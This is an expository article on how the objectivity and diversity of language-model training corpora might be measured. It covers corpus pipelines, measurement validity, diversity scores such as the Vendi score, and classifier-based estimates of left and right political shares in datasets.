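# Measuring objectivity and diversity in AI training data

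## What would it mean to measure the objectivity and diversity of a training corpus?

A language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. It learns to do this from a very large collection of text, its training corpus. Most of the facts, phrasings and opinions that a model can draw on come from that corpus, so regulators, developers and critics want it to be objective and diverse. China's rules on generative AI, for example, name the two qualities together. Neither quality has a unit of measurement, so anyone who wants to check a corpus for them first has to decide what to count, which version of the text to use, and why the resulting number measures objectivity or diversity.

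### How developers make a corpus

Most large corpora begin with a web crawl, in which software follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. The best-known public supplier is Common Crawl, a non-profit foundation whose October 2026 archive holds 2.16 billion pages, about 408 trillion bytes of uncompressed content. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that the August archive drew on 33.1 million registered web domains (addresses such as example.org). No team of readers could get through even one month's archive, so any claim about the contents of a web corpus rests on software, a small sample, or both.

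A raw archive needs a lot of processing before a model can learn from it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives document counts for most steps of that process for Dolma 3, an open corpus from the Allen Institute for AI. The process started with 104 crawl archives, which held 252.6 billion documents.

1. Software stripped out the page code and kept the readable text.
2. Simple rules dropped spam and adult sites, pages of extreme length, and pages full of symbols or repetition. A small language classifier kept only English. These filters removed 84.6% of the documents and left 38.8 billion.
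3. The team removed duplicates. Exact copies made up 67% of what remained, and near-copies made up 23% of the rest. A last pass cut repeated passages inside documents. About 9.7 billion documents survived.
4. Two more classifiers sorted every document into one of 24 topics and one of 20 quality grades.
5. The team decided how much to take from each topic and grade, and how much to add from other places, such as academic PDFs and computer code. To choose the proportions they trained many tiny models on different mixtures and compared the results.

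The pool of cleaned text contained 9.31 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the final training mix contained 5.93 trillion. Web pages make up 76.1% of the mix, academic PDFs 13.6% and code 6.9%. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together make up 0.04%.

Each of these steps changes the data, so an audit of the pool would misdescribe the data the model was trained on. Code is about 1.5% of the Dolma 3 pool but 6.9% of the mix, because the team repeated much of it. Within the web text, the recipe could drop the lowest-scoring documents on a topic and use the highest-scoring ones up to seven times.

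There are good reasons to remove duplicates. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), on a small Chinese and English model, describes a drop-down menu of month names that appeared 156,000 times in crawled text. But copies are also evidence of how widely a text was distributed. If 300 newspapers reprint one agency story, it counts 300 times before deduplication and perhaps once afterwards. The Dolma 3 team kept the most recently crawled copy from each cluster of near-copies, so the remaining copy may have the web address of any of the 300 newspapers. Counting the copies makes sense if a corpus is meant to reflect what people read, but not if it is meant to reflect the range of what people wrote.

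Filter rules that look harmless can also shift the content. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CuraWeb*, applied a standard set of rules and their own looser set to the same 39.1 billion English web documents. The standard rules kept 12.7 billion and the looser ones 34.2 billion. One standard rule drops pages with a low share of alphabetic characters, which removes garbled text but also mathematics. Li and colleagues take the gap as proof that the usual rules discard too much useful text. The counts alone don't prove this, since a later filter of their own removed another 11 billion documents, but they show how much can depend on a threshold that nobody chose with diversity in mind.

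Pipelines also lose information about where and when a text appeared. *CORTEX* (2026) presents another web corpus and lists the processing steps used for four earlier ones. None of the four pipelines extracts metadata such as a page's publication date. Without that date, it is hard to grade a statement that was true in 2015 and false in 2025.

Training then runs in stages. The first and largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from the general corpus. Olmo 3 next went through a short middle stage on 100 billion tokens of more selective and partly machine-written text. Post-training comes last and uses smaller, curated datasets to shape how the model answers. These include sample answers to imitate, pairs of better and worse answers, and exercises with a reward for success. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) describes this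 order, from generic text to specific tasks, as typical of large models. Measuring only the pretraining corpus therefore leaves out the text that developers chose to influence the model's answers.

### Constructs and measurements

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) introduces computer scientists to the tools social scientists use to measure things that can't be observed directly. An abstract property such as socioeconomic status is called a construct, and the rule that turns it into something one can count or score is an operationalization. Income is a simple operationalization of socioeconomic status, but it is misleading for an artist with a large fortune and a small income. Diversity and objectivity are also constructs. A count of web domains, or a classifier's label for each document, is an operationalization, and treating it as the property itself causes problems.

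Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, reviewed 135 image and text datasets that their makers had presented as more diverse. Only 52.9% came with an explicit reason for wanting diverse data. Some curators assumed that a large dataset would be diverse. Among the image datasets described as having diverse weather, one used three weather categories and another used nine.

A measure has validity to the extent that it captures the intended construct. Jacobs and Wallach treat this as a matter of degree, never a box to tick, and divide it into seven aspects. Three of them come up constantly with corpora:

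- Content validity: the measure covers every relevant part of the construct. A viewpoint score that looks only at party politics leaves out disputes over diet, religion and schooling.
- Convergent validity: the measure agrees with other, already tested measures of the same construct. If software ranks ten corpora by slant, trained readers who rank samples from them should arrive at much the same order.
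- Predictive validity: the measure predicts other things that ought to go with the construct. Models that learn from a corpus with a high viewpoint score should be able to set out more sides of a dispute.

Two measures can agree because they share the same flaw. Jacobs and Wallach point out that two scores for the risk that a defendant will reoffend will tend to agree if both use arrests as a stand-in for crimes. Both scores will then miss crimes that led to no arrest. Similarly, two slant classifiers trained on the same labelled articles could agree because they learned the same errors from the labels.

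Predictive validity has a different limitation, because it concerns a number's usefulness more than its meaning. A faithful count of the viewpoints in a corpus might fail to predict a model's answers because post-training changed them. Conversely, a model's performance can rise because it learned a shortcut rather than because the data became more diverse, yet the makers of 48.5% of the datasets in the review by Zhao and colleagues offered performance as evidence for their data.

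A measure should also give the same result when someone repeats it. Measurement theory calls this reliability, but "repeatability" avoids confusion with the reliability of newspapers. Jacobs and Wallach recount the case of a respected New York teacher with more than 26 years of experience, who scored 6 out of 100 on a statistical model of teaching effectiveness one year and 96 the next, though teaching does not change that fast. Repeatability is harder to test for a corpus because the web does change quickly. About a third of the addresses in the August 2026 crawl were new to Common Crawl. Zhao and colleagues suggest collecting a dataset again by the same method to see whether its diversity holds up, but note that an election in the meantime can change what people post. Scoring the same frozen text twice avoids this problem, but it tests only the scorer.

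Averaging repeated measurements reduces random error but not systematic bias. Jacobs and Wallach write the $n$th reading of a person's height as $\hat{h}_n = h + \epsilon_n$, the true height plus an error. If the errors scatter evenly around zero, the average of many readings approaches $h$. If the readings come from dating profiles, where both men and women exaggerate their height slightly and men exaggerate more, averaging does not remove the bias. A slant classifier that treats one side's vocabulary as neutral has the same problem, because it returns the same wrong score every time.

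When a dataset is meant to capture viewpoints, seeking agreement among labelers can even damage the construct being measured. If several people label an article and only the majority label is kept, the dissenting readings are lost. Zhao and colleagues see a conflict between seeking agreement and preserving the range of perspectives such a dataset is supposed to hold.

*Measuring Data* (Mitchell, Luccioni and colleagues, 2022) requires a measurement of data to quantify the magnitude of some property, follow from the data's own composition, and rest on units such as words or sentences. It sorts existing measures into distance, density, diversity, tendency (such as averages) and association. Average sentence length fits this definition, but truth fits it badly because the composition of the sentence "The bridge opened in 1931" doesn't establish when the bridge opened. Checking the date requires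 a source outside the corpus, which can also be wrong.

Many of the measures that do fit the definition also depend on something outside the corpus. Perplexity, for instance, measures how poorly a particular language model predicts a text, so two corpora can be compared on it only if the same model scored both. Mitchell and colleagues warn that figures without this kind of context can give subjective evaluations an "undeserved veneer of objectivity".

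Some constructs also have no agreed meaning. Jacobs and Wallach argue that disputes over mathematical definitions of fairness are really disputes over what fairness is, and so over values. Balance in a corpus looks like a similar case. Suppose that 70% of a population favours a policy, 25% opposes it and 5% wants something else entirely. One reader will call a corpus balanced if each position gets a third of the text, another if the text splits 70, 25 and 5, and another if the shares follow the weight of the evidence. A better classifier would not resolve their disagreement, because they could agree on how much text each position gets and still disagree about whether the corpus is balanced.

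### Four properties in two words

The phrase "objective and diverse" combines at least four properties. Factual accuracy is the share of checkable claims in a text or corpus that are true. Source reliability is a publisher's or website's record of publishing accurate material and correcting its errors. Neutrality is the absence of slant in how a text presents a disputed matter. Viewpoint diversity is how many positions on disputed questions a corpus contains and how evenly it represents them. Accuracy, source reliability and neutrality are all called objectivity, so anyone who uses that word should say which they mean.

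A few invented documents are enough to pull these apart. Imagine that a town council has just capped rents.

A magazine article reports that 40 landlords have since sold flats and that rents outside the cap rose by 6%. Every checkable claim in the article is true, but it is plainly slanted because it quotes only landlords, calls the cap a "seizure", and leaves out that evictions fell by a quarter.

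A short news item can give supporters and opponents equal room and avoid loaded words, but still be false. For example, it might say that the council passed a cap by nine votes to two when the real vote was six to five. A test of tone would miss this error, even though the false figure favours one side by suggesting a consensus that did not exist.

A regional newspaper has a decades-long record of careful reporting and prompt corrections, but one page on its site says the ordinance caps annual increases at 3%, when the actual cap is 5%. A filter that scores pages by their site's record would pass that page and reject a correct page about the same ordinance from a site with a terrible record.

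Viewpoint diversity is a property of collections, so it can't be judged from any one of these documents alone. It can also conflict with the other qualities. For example, adding an essay that defends an otherwise missing position with made-up statistics raises a corpus's viewpoint diversity but lowers its factual accuracy. Asking for both qualities doesn't specify how much of one to give up for more of the other.

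### Document, source and corpus

Each property takes a different form depending on whether one scores a single document, everything from one source, or the whole corpus.

| Property | One document | One source | Whole corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Share of its checkable claims that are true | Share of true claims across the publisher's pages | Share of true claims across all the text, repeats included |
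| Source reliability | Only an inference from the publisher's record | Record of accuracy and corrections | Share of text from publishers with a good record |
| Neutrality | Slant in its wording and choice of facts | Usual slant of its pages, and the direction | Amount of slanted text, and whether the slants lean one way |
| Viewpoint diversity | Positions that it sets out | Positions across the publisher's pages | Number of positions and evenness of their shares |

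The balance of a corpus can't be inferred from the neutrality of its individual documents. If campaigners for the rent cap wrote half of a 1,000-article corpus and campaigners against it wrote the other half, no article would be neutral, but the collection would be evenly split between the two positions. If all 1,000 articles instead came from a single news agency and were neutral in tone, the document scores would look perfect, but one newsroom would have decided which events to cover, whom to call for comment and which positions to treat as respectable. If the agency got a figure wrong, the corpus might repeat the mistake many times and contain nothing to contradict it.

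The choice of documents can slant a corpus even if every document is accurate and neutral. For example, a corpus might contain 900 such reports about landlords in a town who sold their properties and 100 about tenants there who kept their homes. Checking each report for accuracy and slant would find no fault. Whether the corpus is slanted depends on how often each thing happened in the town, which can't be determined from the reports alone.

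The balance of a corpus also depends on the unit of counting. If the 500 campaign articles for the cap average 400 words and the 500 against it average 1,200, the corpus splits 50–50 by document and 25–75 by word. A model learns from tokens, so the split by word is closer to the split in its training. The split by source may be different again. If one campaign office wrote everything in favour and 200 separate authors wrote the rest, it is 1 to 200. Counts of sources are also easy to inflate. Stoltz and colleagues repeat the old warning that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target, and a developer who needed a longer list of sources could add thousands of nearly empty websites without adding any new opinions.

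## How is the diversity of a text collection turned into a number?

Counting websites or authors is the crudest way to score diversity, and researchers have proposed dozens of others. Each requires choosing what makes one text different from another and how to combine many differences into a single number.

### What dataset makers mean by diversity

Dataset makers differ widely in the kind of diversity they have in mind. Zhao and colleagues sorted 135 datasets by the kind their makers intended and found five kinds, with some datasets falling under more than one.

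- Composition (58 datasets): variety in what each item contains, such as its language and vocabulary, or the objects in a photograph.
- Source (26): variety in where the items come from, such as several websites or countries.
- Domain (18): variety in topic area, such as academic disciplines or television genres.
- Subject (16): variety among the people who appear in the data, for example in age, gender or nationality.
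- Annotator (2): variety among the people who label the data.

None of the five is viewpoint diversity. The definition of composition includes the word "viewpoint", but between objects and image properties, so it presumably means camera angle. Political affiliation appears only as something that might vary among annotators. The review covered papers only up to September 2022 and included many image datasets, so it is weak evidence about how developers describe pretraining corpora. Still, it shows that a dataset can fairly be called diverse for reasons unrelated to the range of opinions it contains.

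A well-defined kind of diversity can also cover less than its name suggests. The Broad Twitter Corpus collected English-language posts from the US, the UK, New Zealand, Ireland, Canada and Australia. This gives it source diversity, but Zhao and colleagues point out that it leaves out English speakers in countries such as Botswana and Singapore. Readers seldom learn of such gaps, since 74.8% of the datasets came with no discussion of the collection method's drawbacks.

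### Effective numbers

Suppose someone sorts every article in a collection by its position on a rent cap and finds four positions. The simplest diversity score is the number of positions, which is 4. The score would still be 4 if one position had 97% of the articles and the others had 1% each, so a useful score has to take the shares into account.

Ecologists have the same problem when they compare forests by their species. Their usual solution, which Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, brought into machine learning, is an effective number: the number of equally common categories that would give the same score as the observed shares. One way to get it starts with Shannon entropy,

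$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of category $i$. Entropy measures how hard it is to guess the position of an article picked at random. If all the articles take the same position, $H$ is 0. With four positions at 25% each it is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, and with eight equal positions it is $\ln 8 \approx 2.08$.

These figures are awkward to read because the number of positions doubled while the entropy rose by only 50%. The exponential, $e^H$, converts them back to 4 and 8. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), a mathematical treatment of such scores, lists the general rule as the replication principle. If $n$ equally large collections have the same pattern of shares but no categories in common, pooling them should multiply the score by $n$.

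If one position instead has 70% of the articles and the other three have 10% each, the large share adds about 0.25 to the entropy and each small share adds about 0.23. $H$ is then 0.94 and $e^H$ is about 2.56. The collection contains four positions but is about as diverse as one with two and a half equally common positions.

The inverse Simpson index is based on the probability that two articles picked at random take the same position. This probability is the sum of the squared shares, which is 0.25 in the even case and 0.52 in the uneven one. The index is 1 divided by this probability, which gives 4 and about 1.92.

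Both scores belong to one family of effective numbers,

$$D_q = \left(\sum_i p_i^{\,q}\right)^{1/(1-q)}$$

in which $q$ is called the order. Order 0 is the plain count of categories. The formula breaks down at exactly $q = 1$, but as $q$ approaches 1 the result approaches $e^H$. Order 2 is the inverse Simpson index. As $q$ grows without limit, only the largest share matters, and the score becomes 1 divided by that share.

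| Shares of four positions | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Infinite order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25% | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 70, 10, 10, 10% | 4 | 2.56 | 1.92 | 1.43 |
| 97, 1, 1, 1% | 4 | 1.18 | 1.06 | 1.03 |

The best order to use depends on the concern. Low orders give rare categories more weight, so they suit someone worried that minority positions will vanish from a corpus, while order 2 or above is better for someone worried that one position will crowd out the rest. Reporting several orders takes almost no extra work.

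Effective numbers above order 0 also favor a particular balance, because they are highest when all shares are equal. The earlier split of 70, 25 and 5% scores about 2.11 at order 1, and equal thirds would score the maximum of 3, so aiming for the maximum means aiming for equal thirds.

The score also depends on how finely an analyst draws the categories. A collection split evenly between supporters and opponents of the cap has an effective number of 2. If the analyst divides the opponents equally into those who object on property-rights grounds and those who expect a housing shortage, the order-1 score rises to 2.83, even though the text is the same. These formulas also treat all categories as equally different, although the two groups of opponents have more in common with each other than with the supporters.

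### Counting words and compressing files

Sorting the texts in a web corpus by the position they take would have to be done for thousands of disputes, so many researchers use scores that need no categories. The simplest scores are calculated from words alone. The type-token ratio divides the number of different words by the total number of words. Distinct-n does the same for runs of $n$ words. Self-BLEU measures how much the short word sequences in each text overlap with those in the others, so a high value means low diversity.

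These scores can be higher for texts that share a viewpoint than for texts that disagree. "The cap protects tenants" and "The cap harms tenants" take opposite positions but contain only five distinct words out of eight, for a ratio of 0.625. "The cap protects tenants" and "This ceiling shields renters" take the same position in eight distinct words, for a ratio of 1.

Compression gives a similar kind of score with less effort. A program such as gzip shrinks a file by replacing repeated strings with short references to their earlier appearance, so the original size divided by the compressed size is a rough measure of repetition. This method is fast and detects boilerplate that a count of single words would miss. But gzip searches only the previous 32,000 bytes or so, so it would miss two identical articles far apart in the file, and the score can change if someone shuffles the documents. Random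 characters also score as the most diverse text, because they barely compress.

### From similarity to the Vendi score

Most newer scores start from an embedding, a list of numbers that a trained model assigns to a text so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Each list defines an arrow from the origin, and the usual measure of similarity between two texts is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine.

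The most common score is the average distance over all pairs of texts. It barely rises when an already varied collection becomes more varied. If the texts form equal groups, with distance 0 inside a group and 1 between groups, the average over random pairs is 0.5 for two groups, 0.75 for four, 0.99 for 100 and 0.995 for 200.

Friedman and Dieng wanted a score that uses similarities but reads as an effective number. To compute the Vendi score for $n$ documents:

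1. Choose a similarity function that gives 1 for a document compared with itself.
2. Fill an $n \times n$ table $K$ with the similarity of every pair, and divide every entry by $n$.
3. Find the eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ of the result. Each one measures how much of the collection lies along one independent direction. None is negative, given a suitable similarity function, and they add up to 1.
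4. Treat the eigenvalues as if they were shares, and take the exponential of their entropy: $\exp(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i)$.

If two documents have a similarity of 0.9, their similarity table, after division by 2, has 0.5 on the diagonal and 0.45 elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are 0.95 and 0.05, and their entropy is about 0.20, which gives a score of about 1.22. The second document therefore counts as about a fifth of a document. The score would rise to 2 if the similarity were 0 and fall to 1 if the similarity were 1.

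The Vendi score includes the earlier formula as a special case. If two documents have a similarity of 1 when they take the same position and 0 otherwise, the eigenvalues are the shares of the positions, and a split of 70, 10, 10 and 10% again gives 2.56. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the other formulas in the family in the same way. It recommends orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity, because they respond to rare items, and infinite order for spotting duplicates.

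Su, Velayuthan and colleagues (2026) used *emb-diversity*, a software tool that computes 22 such measures, to calculate the Vendi score for samples of 1,000 lines from a public corpus. Lines from news alone scored 90. The score was 138 with abstracts of scientific papers mixed in, 179 with material from the code-hosting site GitHub, and 203 with text from YouTube. Over the same four samples, the average distance rose only from 0.81 to 0.95. The Vendi score is much easier to interpret, because a score of 203 means that the sample is as varied as 203 completely dissimilar lines.

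That interpretation holds only for one embedding, though. In another test, the team compared about 800 essays by people with essays by language models on the same topics. The human essays scored 89.0 and the machine-written ones 83.8 with an embedding trained to capture meaning, but 3.3 and 1.57 with one trained to capture style. The human essays were therefore only slightly more diverse in meaning but about twice as diverse in style, so readers can't tell which kind of diversity a Vendi score measures unless the report names the embedding.

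Sometimes the choice of which features to compare reverses the ranking. *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (Sourget, Claßen et al., 2026) scored nine sets of handwritten digit images. The set with thickened strokes had the lowest Vendi score when it was computed from raw pixels and the highest when it was computed from the directions of edges.

Embedding size also limits the score. If similarity comes from embeddings with 384 numbers, a common size, the documents can spread over at most 384 independent directions, so the score cannot exceed 384 however many documents the collection has.

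### Two scores built on other ideas

The Task2Vec diversity coefficient, from *Beyond Scale* (Miranda, Lee and colleagues, 2023), is the average cosine distance between embeddings of random batches of text from a corpus. To embed each batch, the researchers take a fresh copy of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and retrain only its last layer on that batch. They then calculate how strongly the model's predictions respond to a small change in each of its weights. The resulting list of numbers, the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, is the batch's embedding.

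Patent texts scored 0.158, a corpus of Wikipedia articles 0.214, and two web-based corpora, C4 and The Pile, scored 0.237 and 0.246 respectively. To give these numbers a scale, Miranda and colleagues built two artificial datasets. One was almost entirely a single repeated token and scored 0.05, and the other was made of random tokens and scored 0.40. Because random text is at the top of the scale, a corpus could raise its score by including garbled pages.

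The coefficient also depends on how the batches are drawn. For a combination of five parts of The Pile, it was 0.217 when each batch mixed the parts and 0.294 when each batch came from a single part, probably because mixed batches all resemble one another.

*Measuring Dataset Diversity from a Geometric Perspective* (Ba, Abolhasani et al., 2026) treats each document as a point and grows a bubble around every point at the same rate. Each point starts as its own cluster. Clusters merge when their bubbles touch, and the method records how long each cluster lasted before it merged into another. The score, called PLDiv, is a quarter of the sum of the squared lifetimes, $\frac{1}{4}\sum_i \ell_i^2$. Well-separated points take longer to merge, so they add much more to the score than points in tight clumps.

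Ba and colleagues drew eight pairs of point clouds in which one cloud had a richer shape than the other. PLDiv put all eight pairs in the intended order, the Vendi score seven, and a third measure three. PLDiv's lead over the Vendi score is narrow, and Ba and colleagues designed both PLDiv and the test. PLDiv is also harder to interpret because it is not an effective number, and doubling all the distances quadruples it.

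### Opposite sides in similar words

All the embedding scores can miss viewpoint diversity, because texts that disagree about the same topic may have similar embeddings. For example, suppose an essay for the rent cap and one against it both discuss landlords, tenants, repairs, evictions and the council, so an embedding might well give them a similarity of 0.9. Their Vendi score would be 1.22. If an essay by the first author in favour of cycle lanes replaced the one against the cap, the similarity might drop to 0.2. The score would then rise to 1.96, although the collection would have lost its only disagreement. These similarities are invented, but research on embeddings suggests that the problem is real.

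Ghafouri, Such and Suarez-Tangil (2024), in *I love pineapple on pizza != I hate pineapple on pizza*, report that models of this kind are very good at grouping texts by topic but poor at separating opposing views on it. Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, gave embedding models a claim and an instruction to find arguments on one side of it. With the best of three models, 39.7% of the arguments returned were on the right topic but the wrong side. The word that specified the side had little effect, since deleting it changed similarity to wrong-side arguments by only 0.036 on average. A diversity score compares documents without any such instruction, so the embedding is even less likely to keep the two sides apart.

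Embeddings can be trained to make this error less often. After Sparacino and colleagues trained the same model on examples of right-side and wrong-side arguments, the error fell to 2%. But on another test set, the training raised the share of results with the right stance but the wrong topic from 5.6% to 12.9%. More varied training examples reduced this trade-off for the stronger models. A stance-aware embedding could in principle be used to compute a Vendi score, but someone would have to check that it works on disputes outside its training data.

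Another remedy is to extract the opinions before measuring anything. *More Is Not More* (2026), a study of opinions produced by language models, first reduces each answer to separate statements of judgment and then averages the cosine distances between them. This removes padding, but the distances still come from a general-purpose embedding, which may place "rents should be capped" and "rents should not be capped" close together. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) describes an attempt to score a range of opinions by embedding similarity, which the researchers dropped because the score was too sensitive to wording.

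*What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) replaces the distances with a count. Its method groups claims that mean the same thing and computes the effective diversity of the groups. For comparison, the researchers also calculated average similarity, which fell by 0.2 from OpenAI's GPT-4o to GPT-5, but they could interpret that figure only as some increase in diversity. Counting groups seems the most promising way to measure the diversity of viewpoints, since the result is again a number of distinct things. However, it again requires categories, and any errors in the grouping affect the result. Attempts to measure the shares of political views in corpora face the same difficulty.

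To expose the problem early, Zhao and colleagues recommend checking that a measure is unrelated to things it is not meant to capture, a property that measurement theory calls discriminant validity. A viewpoint score that rises sharply when someone adds recipes to a corpus of political essays fails this check, though it may still be a good measure of topics.

### What a good measure should do

Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Measuring Diversity*, propose three conditions for any score that works from distances between a fixed number of items.

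- Monotonicity: if some items move further apart and none move closer together, the score should rise.
- Uniqueness: a collection should score higher with a new item than with a duplicate in its place.
- Continuity: a tiny change in the distances should never make the score jump.

They checked 14 existing measures and found that none meets all three. Average distance fails on uniqueness. For 16 points in a square with sides of 1, the highest possible average is 0.91, which comes from putting four points on each corner. Spreading the points evenly over the square gives only 0.71. A developer who selected documents to maximize this score could end up with groups of near-copies from the extremes and nothing in between.

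The Vendi score fails on both monotonicity and uniqueness. In one example with three arrows in a plane, Mironov and Prokhorenkova turned the third arrow further away from the other two, and the score fell from 1.941 to 1.916. It fell because the eigenvalues measure spread along lines, and opposite arrows lie along the same line. Two exactly opposite arrows, with a cosine of −1, have a Vendi score of 1, the same as two copies of one document. Text embeddings rarely produce such strongly negative values, but an embedding that placed the two sides of a dispute at opposite ends of a line would need a different similarity function for the score to count them as different.

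The newer PLDiv also handles duplicates poorly. If three points lie on a line at 0, 0 and 1, moving one of the duplicates to the midpoint makes all three points distinct but halves the sum of the squared lifetimes.

Mironov and Prokhorenkova constructed two measures that satisfy all three conditions. Both are NP-hard to compute, so in practice they might work for a list of 100 recommendations but not for a corpus.

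It is also debatable whether a corpus measure should satisfy all three conditions. Mironov and Prokhorenkova treat diversity as coverage, the extent to which a collection reaches every part of the space of possible items. Duplicates add nothing to coverage, but they can affect balance. Suppose a collection has nine different articles in favour of the cap and two copies of one article against it. Replacing the second copy with a tenth supporting article satisfies the uniqueness condition but makes the split between the two positions more lopsided.

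Mathematical conditions can't show what a score measures in real text. In *We Need to Measure Data Diversity in NLP*, Nguyen and Ploeger (2025) say that language researchers rarely ask this question. They want researchers to define which kind of diversity they mean, justify the measure they choose, and test it with the tools of social science. One such test, for concurrent validity, checks whether the measure can distinguish collections known to differ in diversity. They also want researchers to state which component of diversity a measure covers, because whether adding data increases diversity can depend on the component. Adding data never reduces the number of categories, but it can make their shares less even.

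Nguyen and Ploeger also raise a practical objection to embedding scores. A developer can see from a low score that the texts are alike, but not what is missing, whereas a table of categories shows the gaps.

*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) is a large test of the kind that two of its co-authors, Nguyen and Ploeger, had called for. It covers 21 measures and three components of diversity: variety (the number of categories), balance (how even their shares are) and disparity (how different the categories are from one another). For each component, the team built series of five collections, each with 10,000 items, in which only that component increased from one collection to the next. They then used rank correlation to check whether each measure put the five in the right order, with 1 meaning a perfect order and 0 meaning no relation.

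Six measures reached at least 0.9 on all three components with little variation between runs when tested on artificial points, but none did on sentences from Wikipedia. Average distance, the most popular measure, lost about half its correlation, and the team advises against using it. Graph Entropy, which adds up the entropy of each text's distances to the others, did best overall, averaging 0.88 against 0.77 for the Vendi score. No measure responded to one component alone, so readers can't tell from a rise in any of these scores whether a corpus gained new categories, evened out its old ones or moved them apart. Some results also changed with the embedding model. Average distance, for example, tracked balance weakly with one model and strongly with another.

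The ranking needs some caution, because Su and colleagues tested only the order of the scores and not their size, and a measure can rank collections well but give a reader little idea of how much they differ. In the *emb-diversity* test with news, abstracts, code and YouTube text, the Vendi score more than doubled, while Graph Entropy stayed between 6,897.5 and 6,902.2. Adding the abstracts to the news even lowered Graph Entropy slightly.

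The Wikipedia categories were topics such as prisons or the history of mathematics, so the benchmark does not test whether a measure detects diversity of viewpoints. Testing that would require collections of essays on the same questions, with a known number of essays on each side and similar vocabulary throughout, so that a measure could not succeed by detecting differences in topic.

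## How is the political mix of a corpus measured, and does it match the model's views?

Embeddings don't separate the two sides of a dispute well, so researchers who study the politics of a corpus usually sort documents into categories instead. Some label each document's overall political leaning, such as left, right or neutral. Others record its stance, which is whether it supports or opposes a specific policy. Language models do most of the sorting because a useful sample can include hundreds of thousands of documents. Researchers can then ask a model trained on the corpus political questions and check whether its answers resemble its training text.

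### Left and right shares in six datasets

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) made the broadest count so far in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* They picked Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, whose training data is published and does not overlap. For Olmo 3, they also had the data from the middle stage of training (Dolmino 3) and from two stages of post-training: supervised fine-tuning on sample answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of better and worse answers.

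The count worked as follows.

1. The team drew random samples of 500,000 documents from Dolma 3 and 200,000 from most of the other datasets, and took the DPO data whole. They left out the parts devoted to code and mathematics, and then any document not in English.
2. Two open language models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B, labelled every document left, neutral or right. The prompt told them to look at partisan vocabulary, agreement with party positions, and what the document emphasized or omitted.
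3. If one model said neutral and the other chose a side, the side won. If they chose opposite sides, Gemma's label won.

| Dataset | Use | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 (1.73–1.82) |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, middle stage | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 (1.59–1.73) |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 (2.17–2.38) |
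| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 (2.45–2.66) |
| Fine-tuning data | Olmo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 (5.75–6.90) |
| DPO data | Olmo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 (4.17–4.80) |

In all six datasets, more than nine in ten documents are neutral, and left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones. The post-training data contains less political text than the pretraining corpora, but its ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents is higher. Data for the older Olmo 2 shows the same pattern, with a ratio of about 2.8 in pretraining and about 12 in fine-tuning.

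The DPO figure is hard to interpret. DPO trains a model toward the preferred answer in each pair and away from the rejected one, so a count of left-leaning text in the data means little unless it separates preferred answers from rejected ones.

The intervals in the table are narrow because the samples are large. They account only for sampling error, so they would be just as narrow if the classifier had mislabelled half the documents.

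### How often the classifier is wrong

Ceron and colleagues tested the classifier on two sets of documents labelled by people. One contains news articles from the 94 most-visited US news outlets of 2019. Two experts placed each article on a seven-point scale from very left to very right, and a third person settled their disagreements. The team used 1,148 left, 1,148 neutral and 627 right articles from this set. The classifier correctly classified 59% of the left articles, 75% of the right ones and 86% of the neutral ones.

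The other test set comes from Dolma. Two annotators recorded the stance of 200 documents on eight policy issues. The team converted these stances into political leanings, which gave 81 left and 64 right documents. The classifier did better on this set, recognizing 81% of the left documents and 89% of the right ones.

These documents were easier to classify than a random sample would be. The team picked them for their similarity to policy statements, then dropped any that took stances on both sides. The set also has no neutral documents, because a text that takes no side on the eight issues could still be political in some other way. That reason is sensible, but leaving out neutral documents means nobody measured how often the classifier gives a political label to a neutral web page.

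For a corpus that is mostly neutral, that error rate matters more than any other. Let $\theta$ be the true share of political documents, Se the classifier's sensitivity (the share of political documents it labels political) and Sp its specificity (the share of neutral documents it labels neutral). As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, the share $p$ that the classifier labels political mixes correct labels with false alarms:

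$$p = \mathrm{Se}\,\theta + (1-\mathrm{Sp})(1-\theta)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the standard prevalence correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

$$\theta = \frac{p + \mathrm{Sp} - 1}{\mathrm{Se} + \mathrm{Sp} - 1}$$

For Dolma 3, $p$ is 6.0%. On the news articles, specificity was 86%, and the published precision and recall figures imply a sensitivity of about 70%. The corrected share is then (0.06 + 0.86 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.86 − 1), or about −14%.

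A negative share of documents is impossible, so at least one of the inputs must be wrong for Dolma 3. The specificity is too low. A classifier that mislabels 14% of neutral documents would label about 14% of a corpus political even if it contained no politics, and this one labelled only 6%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applies the correction to a different task, states the general condition that the observed share must be at least 1 minus the specificity. On Dolma 3, specificity must therefore be at least 94%.

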